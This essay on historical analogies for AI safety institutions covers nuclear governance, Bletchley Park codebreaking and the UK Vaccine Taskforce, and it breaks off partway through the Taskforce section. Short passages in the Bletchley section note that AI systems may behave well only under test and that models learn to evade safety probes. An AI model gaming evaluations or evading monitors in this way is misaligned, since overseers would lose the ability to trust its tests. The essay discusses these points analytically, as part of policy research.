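# Historical analogies for AI safety research and governance institutions

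## How an institutional analogy works and how to test one

Governments, companies and researchers have been setting up organisations to make artificial intelligence (AI) safe, and many of their designers model them on older ones. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating AI, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Others want a government effort like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or a shared laboratory like CERN, the European centre for particle physics. Each of these is an institutional analogy, an argument that an AI body should copy the organisation of an earlier body because the two face similar problems. The earlier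 body is called the source case.

These arguments often use the following AI terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Compute is the chips and machine time that developers need to train and run a system. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained system, and anyone who holds them can copy them like any other file. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks.

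Comparisons with organisations are only a small share of the analogies people draw for AI. In 2023, Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, a black box), how it works (an agent, an optimisation process), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (a weapon, an adviser) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, a source of catastrophic risk). The choice of analogy matters because each one leads policymakers to a different remedy. A legislator who thinks of an AI system as a product will turn to product-safety law, which, Maas notes, misses the risks that arise while a developer is still building the system.

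Maas doubts that a comparison with an organisation is more modest than any of these, although it appears to concern only budgets, members and powers. People who propose an IAEA or a CERN for AI usually also imply a comparison between AI and nuclear material or particle physics, which affects whether their audience thinks a global body is necessary or feasible.

Such framing has a real but limited effect. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing, while people who read about it as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures. A majority of the virus group still preferred tougher policing. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* reports a study which found that historical comparisons in foreign policy shifted public opinion by about 7 percent.

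### The steps of the argument

An institutional analogy has four steps. A writer chooses a source case, credits its success to a particular feature, claims that AI resembles the original problem in the relevant way, and recommends that an AI body have the same feature. For nuclear inspection, the argument is roughly as follows. An international agency has been able to monitor nuclear material for decades because the material is physical and states let inspectors in. Frontier AI also depends on scarce physical goods, in this case chips. An international agency should therefore inspect the data centres that house them.

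An analogy can go wrong at any one step even when the others are sound. *In defence of applied history*, the historian John Tosh's survey of 36 policy papers by fellow historians, describes several cases from outside AI. In one, ministers had the source case wrong. When Britain's Labour government created foundation hospitals, it appealed to the self-governing hospitals from before the Second World War. John Mohan replied that those hospitals had hardly been the mutual, locally responsive bodies that ministers described, and that their independence went with very unequal provision across the country.

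Western countries industrialised behind tariffs, as Ha-Joon Chang pointed out, so people who urge poor countries to grow rich through free trade, as the West supposedly did, have chosen the right case but misidentified the policy it supports. An analogy can also fail because the two cases are too different. In 2003 American officials played down the difficulties of occupying Iraq by citing Japan's progress after 1945. John Dower observed that the occupiers of Japan, by contrast, had considerable legitimacy in the eyes of the defeated, had no compelling economic interest to distort their actions, and could turn the defeated ruler into a symbol of continuity.

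A fair comparison can also lead to a recommendation that goes too far. When President Truman sent troops to South Korea in June 1950, he had in mind the League of Nations' failure to stop a series of aggressors in the 1930s. The parallel supported driving the invaders out and restoring the border. But Truman then ordered his forces into North Korea, and China entered the war and pushed them back.

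### Two columns, and what they leave out

The Korean example comes from *Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a Harvard course for legislators, ambassadors and military officers. As The New York Review of Books described their method, decision-makers first separate what they know about the present situation from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list the likenesses and differences between the present and the past case that came to mind. The Belfer Center's *Applied History Manifesto* describes May's version, which uses a single sheet of paper with the analogy written at the top and two columns below, headed "similar" and "different". The manifesto advises anyone who cannot find at least three entries for each column to consult a historian. One of the manifesto's authors compared Europe in 1914 with the present rivalry between the United States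 and China this way. He found seven likenesses and seven differences, and concluded that war was more likely than he had thought, though still unlikely.

Neustadt and May's favourite example of success is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recounts how Kennedy's advisers tested historical comparisons. The likeness between an American air strike on Cuba and Japan's surprise attack on Pearl Harbor helped turn Kennedy against the strike. The advisers examined and dropped parallels with the Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade. This is weak evidence for the method, since Neustadt and May chose the case themselves and wrote the method down a quarter-century later, but it does show that people under great pressure can examine an analogy before they act on it.

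Filling in the columns does not stop someone from reaching a conclusion they have already chosen. In 1965 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether the French war in Vietnam was a useful analogy for the American one. He found many differences and almost no likenesses. France had fought for a colony, with half a million troops, an unstable government and an unhappy public. The United States was backing an independent country, had committed little, and had an administration fresh from a large election victory. But Bundy had compared the beginning of the American war with the end of the French one. If he had chosen France in 1950 or 1951, before it committed half a million men, several of his differences would have been smaller or absent.

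The columns also don't show how much each entry matters. A planner can list ten likenesses that don't affect the outcome and one difference that makes the analogy fail. Tosh identifies what matters by asking whether the "enabling conditions" of a past pattern still exist. His example is Hera Cook's paper on calls for Britain to return to pre-1960s sexual morality. Cook concluded that the old pattern was obsolete because it had depended on unreliable contraception and low wages for young women, and neither was coming back. In an analogy for AI, an enabling condition is a circumstance that made the source case work and must also hold for AI if the lesson is to apply.

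With that addition, the method comes down to four questions about any model for an AI body:

1. What did the original organisation do?
2. Which enabling conditions did it rely on?
3. Do those conditions hold for AI now?
4. What has any AI body built on the model achieved?

The first question is needed because an organisation's reputation can differ greatly from its daily work, as it did with the pre-war hospitals. The answer about AI needs a date because a condition that held when someone made a proposal may have lapsed by the time anyone acts on it. The last question has no counterpart in Neustadt and May, who wrote for presidents who had days to decide and could not run a trial first. Designers of AI bodies are better placed, since some of the models have already been copied and the copies have a track record. A failed copy is evidence against the model only if it reproduced the feature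 that mattered, and a successful copy may have succeeded for some other reason.

### Forty-three lessons from nuclear history

Writers who worry about catastrophic risks from AI draw most often on nuclear history. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from it. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for articles and reports in English, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, including the Cold War. She excluded works that mention the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that make no recommendation for AI, and works that only propose extending existing international law to cover a particular use of AI.

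Hatz sorted the 43 by the problem each addresses:

- **Early development.** These writers study the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first attempts at control, when scientists could see what was coming and governments had no rules for it.
- **International security and strategy.** Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined a model of an arms race with one of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
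- **International institutions and agreements.** Much of this work concerns verification, meaning how one state can check that another is keeping its word. Baker argued that the difficulties could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and if governments prepare the techniques in advance.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** The models here are the rules for nuclear power stations, under which an operator must show that certain risks stay below a threshold fixed beforehand. Hatz finds this group the most hopeful about transferring what it has learned.

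Many critics think comparing AI to nuclear weapons is misguided because the two technologies differ too much. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, experts disagree about its dangers, and it changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that writers use the nuclear comparison in three ways that do not require the technologies to be closely alike.

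One use of an analogy is to supply vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would perish, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". In their version, each power refrains from seeking dominance through AI because its rivals could sabotage the attempt. Starting from the old term helps writers state exactly how the new situation differs.

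Nuclear history also provides warnings. Ord, for example, concluded from Soviet spying on the bomb programme that nobody should put off AI safety work in the hope that secrecy will leave time for it at the end. Differences between the two cases are useful too, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, the comparison widens the range of policies that people will discuss. Statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority, and knowing this makes a similar proposal for AI seem less outlandish.

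Hatz's reply succeeds for those three uses but doesn't answer the critics' main point. Someone who wants to found an inspectorate on the nuclear pattern is using the analogy as a template, and a template does need the enabling conditions to match. Widening the options affects what people will listen to, but it gives no reason to think that a bold plan would work, least of all when the historical plan failed. Her selection rules also bias the sample somewhat, because a writer who decides that nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI is less likely to draw a recommendation from it, and so less likely to be among the 43.

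Critics of an analogy can also be careless with history. Some say that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none. Röhrlich answers that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments settled it through long political, legal and technical negotiation. If she is right, AI's lack of a clear line is a weaker objection, because the founders of nuclear institutions did not have one either.

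### Which technology is AI like?

Another way to avoid relying too heavily on a single case is to compare several. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering on four characteristics. He chose these technologies because influential people were already proposing to borrow from their governance, and because they differ from one another in useful ways.

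| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Both civilian and military uses? | Hard for new developers to enter? | Physical parts that someone can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the policies of the mid-1970s, and Vermeer warns that the threat has changed since.

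Vermeer uses encryption as a cautionary example. Until the 1970s the US government was almost the only user of serious cryptography. Then academics invented public-key methods, which made strong encryption practical in ordinary commercial products. The National Security Agency tried and failed to stop funding for this research and limit its spread. In 1979 it began talking openly with universities instead, and for a while the two sides agreed on a limited security review. The agreement gradually broke down as online banking and commerce came to depend on encryption while the government kept treating strong encryption as a munition and restricting its export. American firms lost customers to foreign competitors, and the users who worried the government most could get strong encryption anyway. Some products shipped with deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and researchers were still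 finding related security holes in 2023. The government lifted most of the controls within a few years of a critical National Academies report in 1996. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights.

Vermeer argues that the right model for AI depends on how dangerous it is, how much it costs to develop, and whether it needs physical things that someone can monitor. If AI threatens broad harm, takes large resources and runs on assets that inspectors can find, elements of nuclear governance may suit it. If the risks are minimal, governments can leave standards largely to private bodies that work by consensus, as they did with the internet. If AI is both dangerous and cheap to develop, strict controls would probably fail as they did with encryption. For that case Vermeer prefers the geneticists'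 approach, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. He adds that agreement may be impossible once the dispute is about ethics as well as safety.

Consensus about the danger is a factor in all of this. Nuclear governance had that consensus, but Vermeer thought AI lacked it in 2024. He acknowledged that an incident might change this by making catastrophic risks clear to the public.

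The scheme is more useful than a search for the one right analogy, but AI does not fit into just one of its categories. Training a frontier system takes enormous amounts of compute, which suggests the nuclear model. Once someone releases or steals the weights, copying them takes almost no resources, and the same system resembles encryption. Vermeer partly anticipates this by making his matching conditional on being able to separate AI research and development into categories. Designers of an institution therefore need to ask whether the enabling conditions hold for each of its tasks, since they may hold for monitoring data centres but not for controlling copies.

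### Limits of the method

Comparing four technologies is better than relying on one, but four is still very few. The political scientist Alexander George called it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case, as most institutional analogies for AI do. Zaidi and Dafoe, two of the writers in Hatz's sample, concede that their own work on the early nuclear years has this problem. With one case, nobody can firmly separate the feature that produced the success from everything else happening at the time. Nobody can rerun the 1940s without that feature either, which is Ord's point about the lack of counterfactuals. The surviving record may also be biased, and people looking for models tend to start with famous successes.

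Tosh argues that the historians he surveyed have less room to pick whatever suits them, because they usually compare whole traditions with a long record. This is his reply to the complaint that an analogy can always be countered with an opposite one. His argument gives little support to a proposal based on one organisation over a few wartime years.

An analogy is safer when it supports a narrower claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends historical case comparison as a policy tool and uses the oil and tobacco industries to argue for transparency, because companies in those industries misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do. It expressly does not claim that AI companies share the motives of oil and tobacco companies or that AI will follow the same path. A lesson like this depends on far fewer assumptions than a plan for a new agency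 does.

It is still an open question whether historical analogies improve decisions about AI. In *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*, Lempert, Welburn and colleagues describe a workshop in which participants used history to work backwards from imagined futures to present policy. They thought combining history with imagined futures was promising, and recommended that future workshops formally test whether the history had helped.

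## Bletchley Park: codebreaking as a model for safety research

Bletchley Park, a country estate in Buckinghamshire, was the headquarters of the Government Code and Cypher School, the British agency that read enemy messages in the Second World War. The British government held its AI summit of November 2023 there for the symbolism, as The Star's *The UK’s AI summit is taking place at Bletchley Park* (2023) reported. In the popular account, a few eccentric geniuses did the impossible because they were left alone. That account needs checking before it is used as a model for AI safety research, because the agency's work stayed secret until 1974 and the account comes largely from memoirs published later.

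### From classicists to bombes

Between the wars the agency was small and poor. It hired mostly linguists, historians and classicists, who had done well against the codes of the First World War because they understood how language works. Enigma, the German cipher machine, was a different problem. Its rotating wheels scrambled each letter, and an operator could set it up in an enormous number of ways, so even a codebreaker who owned an Enigma machine needed the right settings to read anything. The historian Christopher Smith writes in *Bletchley Park and Big Science* (2021) that by 1939 the agency had largely given up on the version the German military used. Frank Birch, a veteran of the First World War, remembered hearing at the start of the Second that all German codes were unbreakable.

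Polish mathematicians had used machinery to read Enigma traffic for a time, and the British learned of this in 1939. Alastair Denniston, who ran Britain's codebreaking agency, followed the Polish example and searched the universities for mathematicians, according to New Electronics' *Bletchley Park*. Much of the hiring went through personal connections and through Oxford and Cambridge. The Open University's *The Bletchley Park connection* points out that this favoured the upper classes. Interviewers asked candidates whether they played chess, did crosswords or knew foreign languages, and asked classicists whether they would like to learn Japanese, according to the London Review of Books' *Bombes, Cribs and Colossi*.

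Two of the mathematicians, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman, were interested in machines. When war broke out, Turing began designing the bombe, an electro-mechanical device for finding Enigma settings, and Welchman soon improved it. The codebreakers guessed some of the German wording behind a stretch of cipher text, which they called a crib. The bombe then ran through the possible settings and stopped at those that fitted the crib. Each bombe was a cabinet over six feet high with about ten miles of wire inside. The British Tabulating Machine Company built them, and the prototype reached Bletchley in May 1940.

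The agency welcomed the idea less warmly than the legend suggests. The bombe was expensive, nobody could be sure it would work, and the internal history of Turing's section describes long and bitter battles over putting it into production. It survived because Birch and Edward Travis, Denniston's deputy, fought for it. By late summer 1941 the agency still had only six bombes. Smith's earlier article, *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Bombe* (2014), argues that the agency mechanised without a plan and only when crises left it no choice.

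### The route of a message

Suppose a German air force unit radios its headquarters to ask for fuel. An operator at a British listening station writes down the Morse, which makes no sense to her. She works for the Y Service, a separate network of about 10,000 people that intercepted enemy signals. Beaumanor, one of its largest stations, had about 1,300 operators and 196 radio sets. Her station sends the text to Bletchley by teleprinter or motorcycle courier.

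At Bletchley, an intercepted message went to Hut 6, which dealt with German army and air force Enigma. If Hut 6 had not yet found the current settings, its cryptanalysts looked for a crib, a piece of German text they expected the message to contain. German signallers repeated themselves, so Bletchley kept vast punch-card indexes of old messages, and about 400 people operated and maintained the machines that sorted them. A machine called a bombe used the crib to find candidate settings, and staff tried each one to see whether the message turned into German. Once one worked, typists could decode the other messages sent with the same settings.

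Hut 6 passed the German text to Hut 3, where a different group translated it, worked out what it meant and decided who should have it. The two huts depended on each other completely, yet security rules kept Hut 3's staff out of Hut 6. Early in the war, the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) then issued the result to the War Office or the Air Ministry, disguised as a report from an agent. The British attributed some of the best material to "Boniface", an invented spy high up in the German state. The commander who received the report could act on the fuel request without knowing that anyone had broken a cipher. In April 1940 as few as 30 officers outside the two agencies knew.

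Reading one message like this is of little use. The listening stations in Britain alone intercepted about 40,000 messages in November 1942, and the arrangement existed to process that many while their contents were still useful.

### A letter to the Prime Minister

By the autumn of 1941 the chain was failing at its cheapest points. On 21 October, Turing, Welchman, Hugh Alexander and Stuart Milner-Barry wrote directly to Winston Churchill. They said they had enough bombes, for which they thanked Travis, but not enough people to do the work around them. The transcript in The National Archives' *A dramatic plea for Churchill’s help from Bletchley Park* shows how small the gaps were:

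- The punch-card section had stopped working nights, so Hut 8, which dealt with naval Enigma, was finding its keys at least twelve hours late every day. The section needed about twenty untrained women clerks.
- Hut 6 had been unable to decode all its traffic from the Middle East since May, for want of about twenty trained typists.
- The codebreakers also wanted members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, known as Wrens, to test the candidate settings that came off the bombes. They had had a promise of this in July.
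- The armed forces could now call up some of the skilled men whom they had so far exempted.

The four had spent months asking through the normal channels. They thought they had failed because their section was very small, its needs were trivial, and the officials who allocated labour could not see why it mattered. Secrecy presumably made this worse, since hardly anyone who assigned typists could know what the typists were for. Churchill did know, and the letter opens by reminding him that he had visited in September.

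The next day Churchill told General Ismay, his chief military assistant, to make sure the codebreakers had everything they wanted "on extreme priority" and to report back when it was done. Ismay went to the Ministry of Labour and to the Admiralty department that handled the Wrens. On 18 November he reported that the staff were arriving very rapidly, though not all had arrived yet.

The letter also caused trouble inside the agency, where the four became known as the "wicked uncles". They had bypassed Denniston and Sir Stewart Menzies, the head of MI6, and Denniston lost his post in February 1942. MI6's official historian, Keith Jeffery, linked his removal directly to the letter. Smith gives a second cause, the fights between sections over whose messages should be run on the few bombes available.

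### The record and the legend

The best study of how Bletchley Park worked is *Decoding Organization* (2012), by the organisation theorist Christopher Grey. It opens with a 1943 memorandum in which Nigel de Grey, the deputy head, joked that anyone proposing an organisation like Bletchley's would be ordered to take a rest cure in an asylum. His point was that it had worked even though staff came from civilian life and from several armed services, each with its own rules, and answered partly to their service and partly to the agency.

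Grey (2013), in *Christopher Grey on Decoding Organization and Book Reviews*, calls the image of Bletchley Park as a place full of male mathematical geniuses "very wide of the mark". The agency had about 130 staff in 1939, according to History Hit's *The Codebreakers* (2018). By Smith's figures, it had just under 3,800 at the end of March 1943 and 8,955 in January 1945. About three quarters of the workforce were women. Running a bombe around the clock took ten operators, most of them Wrens, and the number of Wrens rose from 159 in March 1942 to 2,546 in the winter of 1944. The four codebreakers' letter had asked for only a few dozen people, so it accounts for little of this growth, most of which resulted from the use of machines.

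Nobody knows the total cost of Bletchley Park, because several ministries paid the staff and the government deliberately hid some of the spending. Smith can document nearly £12 million, compared with about £7.4 million for a King George V-class battleship, and thinks the true figure was far higher.

*From Bletchley Park to NICE* (Lamont, 2012), a health researcher's summary of Grey's book, describes how Bletchley Park was run. An American naval officer who arrived in 1942 was amazed to find no organisational chart. There were 47 fairly autonomous sections, and many of the staff never learned that anyone had broken Enigma. One couple who had both worked there did not tell each other for thirty years. Much of the coordination depended on friendship. The heads of the naval and army huts, who were competing for bombe time, had known each other at university and could settle disputes between themselves.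 Grey calls this arrangement "organised anarchy". The cryptanalysts and translators kept the freedom of an academic department, while machine operators worked shifts on something like a factory floor.

Historians disagree about which of these features produced the success. R. A. Ratcliff, who compared the British and German efforts, credits centralisation and the production line. Lamont draws nearly the opposite lesson from Grey, that Bletchley may have succeeded because of its disorder and internal tensions. An AI body that wanted to copy Bletchley would have to choose between these explanations, and a single case can't show which is right.

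How much Bletchley's codebreaking achieved is also uncertain. Harry Hinsley, who worked there and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, suggested that the codebreaking shortened the war by two to four years. Grey notes that Hinsley himself thought such estimates dubious.

### Lessons people draw for AI safety

Few people who cite Bletchley in connection with AI have looked at it this closely. *Why Security Fundamentals Still Matter for AI*, an undated web article, proposes a "Bletchley Park model" for the team that handles AI safety and security inside a company. The team would bring together people with many kinds of talent around one mission, like the group that gathered at Bletchley in 1939, who according to the article had almost nothing else in common. The article is a thin source, and it gets the history wrong. The early recruits had a good deal in common, often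 including their university and their friends, and Grey thinks those ties made up for the missing structure.

Laird (2026) draws a better lesson in *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age*, stressing the large workforce, many of them young women, whose disciplined labour made the machines useful. He is writing about military and economic competition, not safety research. Applied to safety, his point would be that a research body needs many engineers and administrators as well as theorists. Bletchley's codebreakers thought the need for forty clerks and typists serious enough to write to the Prime Minister.

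The idea of setting mathematicians to work on an urgent problem has more support, but little of that support draws on the Bletchley analogy. Physics World's *What role should physicists play in AI safety?* (2023) opens with the codebreakers, mostly because the summit was taking place at Bletchley Park. Tsimerman's *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (2026) argues on general grounds that mathematics can contribute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, has acted on the idea. Irving's *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025) describes a £15 million fund and an invitation-only conference, both meant to bring more specialists in complexity theory, learning theory and software verification into safety work, including people new to it.

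Bletchley offers a precedent for recruiting mathematicians to alignment research. Shiu (2024) describes a major influx of mathematicians, including established figures such as Max Newman and Henry Whitehead, into work that linguists had dominated. But the agency had employed a few mathematicians since at least 1929, and for ten years they changed very little. Smith uses this against the view that the arrival of scientists transformed the agency. By 1940 the mathematicians also had a Polish demonstration that Enigma could be broken, a manufacturer and a £100,000 budget for the first bombe, and the war was going badly. Recruiting mathematicians to work on alignment would not by itself reproduce these other conditions.

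Laird's main lesson is that the advantage came from combining people and machines, and the historical record supports him. A bombe was useless without a crib, which took human judgement and a good index, and its output was useless until somebody tested it. The later Colossus, an electronic computer that the Post Office engineer Tommy Flowers and his team built in eleven months for a harder German cipher, also depended on human work before and after it ran. AI researchers already work in a similar way. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that Resolution, a safety start-up, used AI agents to turn a large piece of geometry into computer-checkable form. A researcher developed the plan with AI agents, which then carried it out. The job took about a week and $135,000, and produced some 600,000 lines for the proof checker Lean.

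Another possible lesson of the 1941 letter is that a research body should be able to reach the head of government. AISI has had this access from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of three AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer. Access helped Bletchley because the obstacle was an allocation of labour that Churchill could change with one handwritten note. It would do much less for a body that was stuck on the research itself.

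Laird also wants governments to use secrecy strategically, as Bletchley did, by choosing what to conceal and what to share with allies. Bletchley had an unusually good reason for secrecy. Welchman warned in 1944 that small improvements in the enemy's machines might yet defeat the codebreakers, so a leak could have ended the whole effort. Even so, John Cairncross, a translator there, was passing material to Moscow. Bletchley's reason for secrecy mostly doesn't apply to AI safety. A method for making AI systems safe does more good the more developers know about it, and an AI system does not usually become more dangerous because its makers have read a paper on alignment. The exception is testing, because a developer who knows exactly what a test contains can train a system to pass it. That is an argument for keeping some test questions private, but not for anything like 47 sealed compartments.

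### Readable German

Bletchley's most important advantage, which gets little attention in these comparisons, was that the codebreakers could easily check their answers. Finding the right settings was extremely hard, but someone who could recognise German could confirm them in a few minutes, because the right settings turned gibberish into German and wrong ones had a negligible chance of producing a sensible message.

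Much of the organisation relied on being able to tell a correct decrypt from a wrong one. The bombe could produce wrong candidates because testers would reject them. Managers could split the work among thousands of people who had no idea what it was for, because a mistake early in the chain would produce nonsense later. The cryptanalysts could have academic freedom because their results could be checked without supervising their methods. A historian told New Electronics that in the early days nobody cared how you broke a key.

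Alignment researchers have no check equivalent to a codebreaker seeing readable German. A system that behaves well under test may be pursuing what its developers intended, or it may have learned to behave well under test, and its answers can look the same either way. The founders of RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit announced in 2026, say that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot establish that important kinds of failure are absent. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced systems. The research organisation FAR.AI formed a similar impression at a meeting of nearly 200 specialists in July 2026. Its report, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists probes that a model learns to evade, evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, and benchmarks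 on which models have overtaken the expert graders.

Lean either accepts Resolution's 600,000 lines or rejects them, so a formal proof can be checked as decisively as a decrypt. But Lean checks only that the theorem follows from its premises. People still have to determine, by argument and experiment, whether the theorem describes a particular trained system well enough to show that the system is safe.

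Codebreakers could check only some of their work. A decrypt showed Hut 3 what a German officer had written, but the officer was sometimes mistaken, and the analysts still had to judge what the message meant. For long periods the cryptanalysts had no sign that they were getting closer to a solution. They knew one existed, though, because German operators decoded the same messages every day and the Poles had broken Enigma from outside. Nobody has yet aligned a system much more capable than people, so alignment researchers cannot be as sure that a solution exists.

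A safety body can adopt Bletchley's division of labour for tasks whose results can be clearly checked, such as proving theorems or finding ways to break a model's safeguards. Where results can't be checked this way, a research group with Bletchley's freedom could go wrong for years without noticing.

### An enemy's cipher, one employer, one government

Enigma belonged to the enemy, and the British could attack it only from outside. Safety researchers who work for an AI developer can look at every number in the system, change how it trains and run it as often as their budget allows. This access doesn't itself bring understanding, but no one at Bletchley had anything like it. A less encouraging parallel is that the target keeps changing. According to History Hit, one British team spent most of the 1930s reconstructing the Italian naval codebook, then had to begin again when the Italians scrapped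 it in 1940. A safety method that depends on how present AI systems work could become obsolete just as suddenly, because of changes made by the researchers' own colleagues.

Churchill's order was effective because in 1941 the state decided where people worked. The Ministry of Labour and the armed services could send typists to Buckinghamshire, and of the 8,955 people at Bletchley in January 1945, 5,599 belonged to the military. A prime minister today can fund a safety institute but cannot assign it the researchers it wants. Those researchers can choose between governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. For example, Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, took leave from the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that within weeks he was also the scientific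 director of a new nonprofit.

Bletchley also knew who wanted its results. Its four main customers, the Admiralty, the War Office, the Air Ministry and the Foreign Office, competed for its attention, but they all belonged to one government fighting one war. Smith points out that they lent the agency staff because they wanted more of its intelligence. A commander who received a decrypt had every reason to use it. Bletchley never had to solve the problem of adoption that safety researchers face, so its arrangements don't help with it. A researcher who finds a better method has to persuade several rival companies to use it, even though it may reduce speed or performance, and the companies that most need it may be the least interested.

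### Two institutes that start from mathematics

Two institutes announced in 2026 are trying to bring mathematical talent to AI safety, and each has named its own model. The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which Tsimerman co-founded, is modelled on university mathematics departments. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes a programme of seminars, working groups and guest lectures in the San Francisco Bay Area. Up to 30 mathematics professors will come for a semester to catch up on the existing theory and work alongside people who build the most advanced AI models. The first full semester begins in January 2027, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving.

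MAISI departs from academic custom in how it publishes. When speed matters, it will skip peer review and release results as lecture notes or blog posts, and Tsimerman says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before the institute opened. The institute is a sensible way to find out quickly whether outsiders have anything to add. But the Bletchley recruits worked on one problem for years, while a professor new to the field who visits for a semester will be due home at about the time they become useful. Much will depend on how many keep working on the problem after they leave.

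RESI, in Cambridge, Massachusetts, takes modern cryptography as its model. Two of its three founders, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, are cryptographers, and the third, Adam Tauman Kalai, left OpenAI's safety team to start it. The founders argue that encryption used to consist of inventing a scheme, watching someone break it and patching it, and that it became a science when researchers defined "secure" precisely and then built schemes that provably met the definition, given stated mathematical assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI safety by first defining the property, then proving what is and is not achievable, and designing systems that have it. Its founders also want to know whether guarantees still hold when several safe parts are combined into a larger system.

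RESI's approach draws on codemaking, where Bletchley's work was codebreaking. Enigma was one of the old schemes, and its makers trusted in its complexity without a definition of what an attacker with a crib and a bombe would be able to do. RESI's approach also responds directly to the missing check, since with a precise definition and a proof, researchers would no longer have to infer safety from good behaviour.

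The difficulty is in defining what to prove. Cryptographers could say what an eavesdropper must not learn, but it is much less clear how to specify that a system does what its users intend in every situation it might meet. An institute could end up proving theorems about a property that is easy to define but irrelevant. RESI's founders count impossibility results as progress, so they would at least report a failure of this sort. Neither institute has a record to judge yet, since MAISI has not held its first full semester and RESI has not settled the topics and leaders of its working groups.

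Recent discoveries in cryptography show the limits of proofs that rest on assumptions. *AI Discoveries Prompt Urgent Call to Strengthen Encryption* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US government said AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use, and that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed a few days later that each had found weaknesses. A cryptographic proof shows that a scheme is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard, and it offers no protection if the problem turns out to be easy. Cryptographers who lose an assumption can keep their definition of security and look for another scheme that meets it. Doing the same with an AI system would mean replacing it after people had come to rely on it, and RESI's founders themselves warn that safety mechanisms become harder to retrofit the more deeply AI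 is built into medicine, finance and defence.

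## The Vaccine Taskforce and the UK's AI institute

When the British government set up its own AI safety body in 2023, it named the Vaccine Taskforce as its model, a much more recent one than Bletchley Park. Ministers had created the taskforce in April 2020 to obtain COVID-19 vaccines, and it was widely regarded as one of the few clear successes of Britain's early response to the pandemic. Like Bletchley, it hired experts quickly and did some of its work in secret, but its main job was to buy vaccines.

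### Ordering vaccines before anyone knew they worked

By the spring of 2020, no regulator had licensed a human vaccine against a coronavirus, and a new vaccine usually took about ten years. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, pressed for a dedicated team with industry experience. In May the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chose Kate Bingham to chair it. Bingham, a venture capitalist who had spent her career investing in new drugs, took the unpaid post for six months and reported directly to Johnson. Her small team combined people from the drug industry, civil servants and specialists in military procurement.

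A company normally tests a vaccine, applies for approval, builds up production and then takes orders. It finishes each step before starting the next because the money is wasted if the vaccine fails. The Taskforce risked public money so that the steps could run at the same time. It signed contracts while trials were still under way, paid for manufacturing capacity and helped companies find trial volunteers through a national register.

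The Taskforce also backed several vaccines in case some failed. By the end of 2020 it had arranged access to seven, about 357 million doses for a population of 67 million. As an illustration, suppose each vaccine had an independent 30 percent chance of working. A government that ordered only one would have a 70 percent chance of ending up with nothing, while one that ordered all seven would have about an 8 percent chance (0.7 to the seventh power). In practice, similar vaccines can fail for the same reason, so the Taskforce chose its seven from four different technologies.

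On 2 December 2020 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, and the first patient outside a trial received it six days later. By mid-February 2021 about 15 million people in the UK had had a first dose. At the time, the government expected to spend up to £11.7 billion on buying and making vaccines, giving them to people in England and supporting the international effort. Three of the seven vaccines accounted for nearly all the doses given, and ministers cancelled the order for another in 2021, but the plan had allowed for some waste of this kind.

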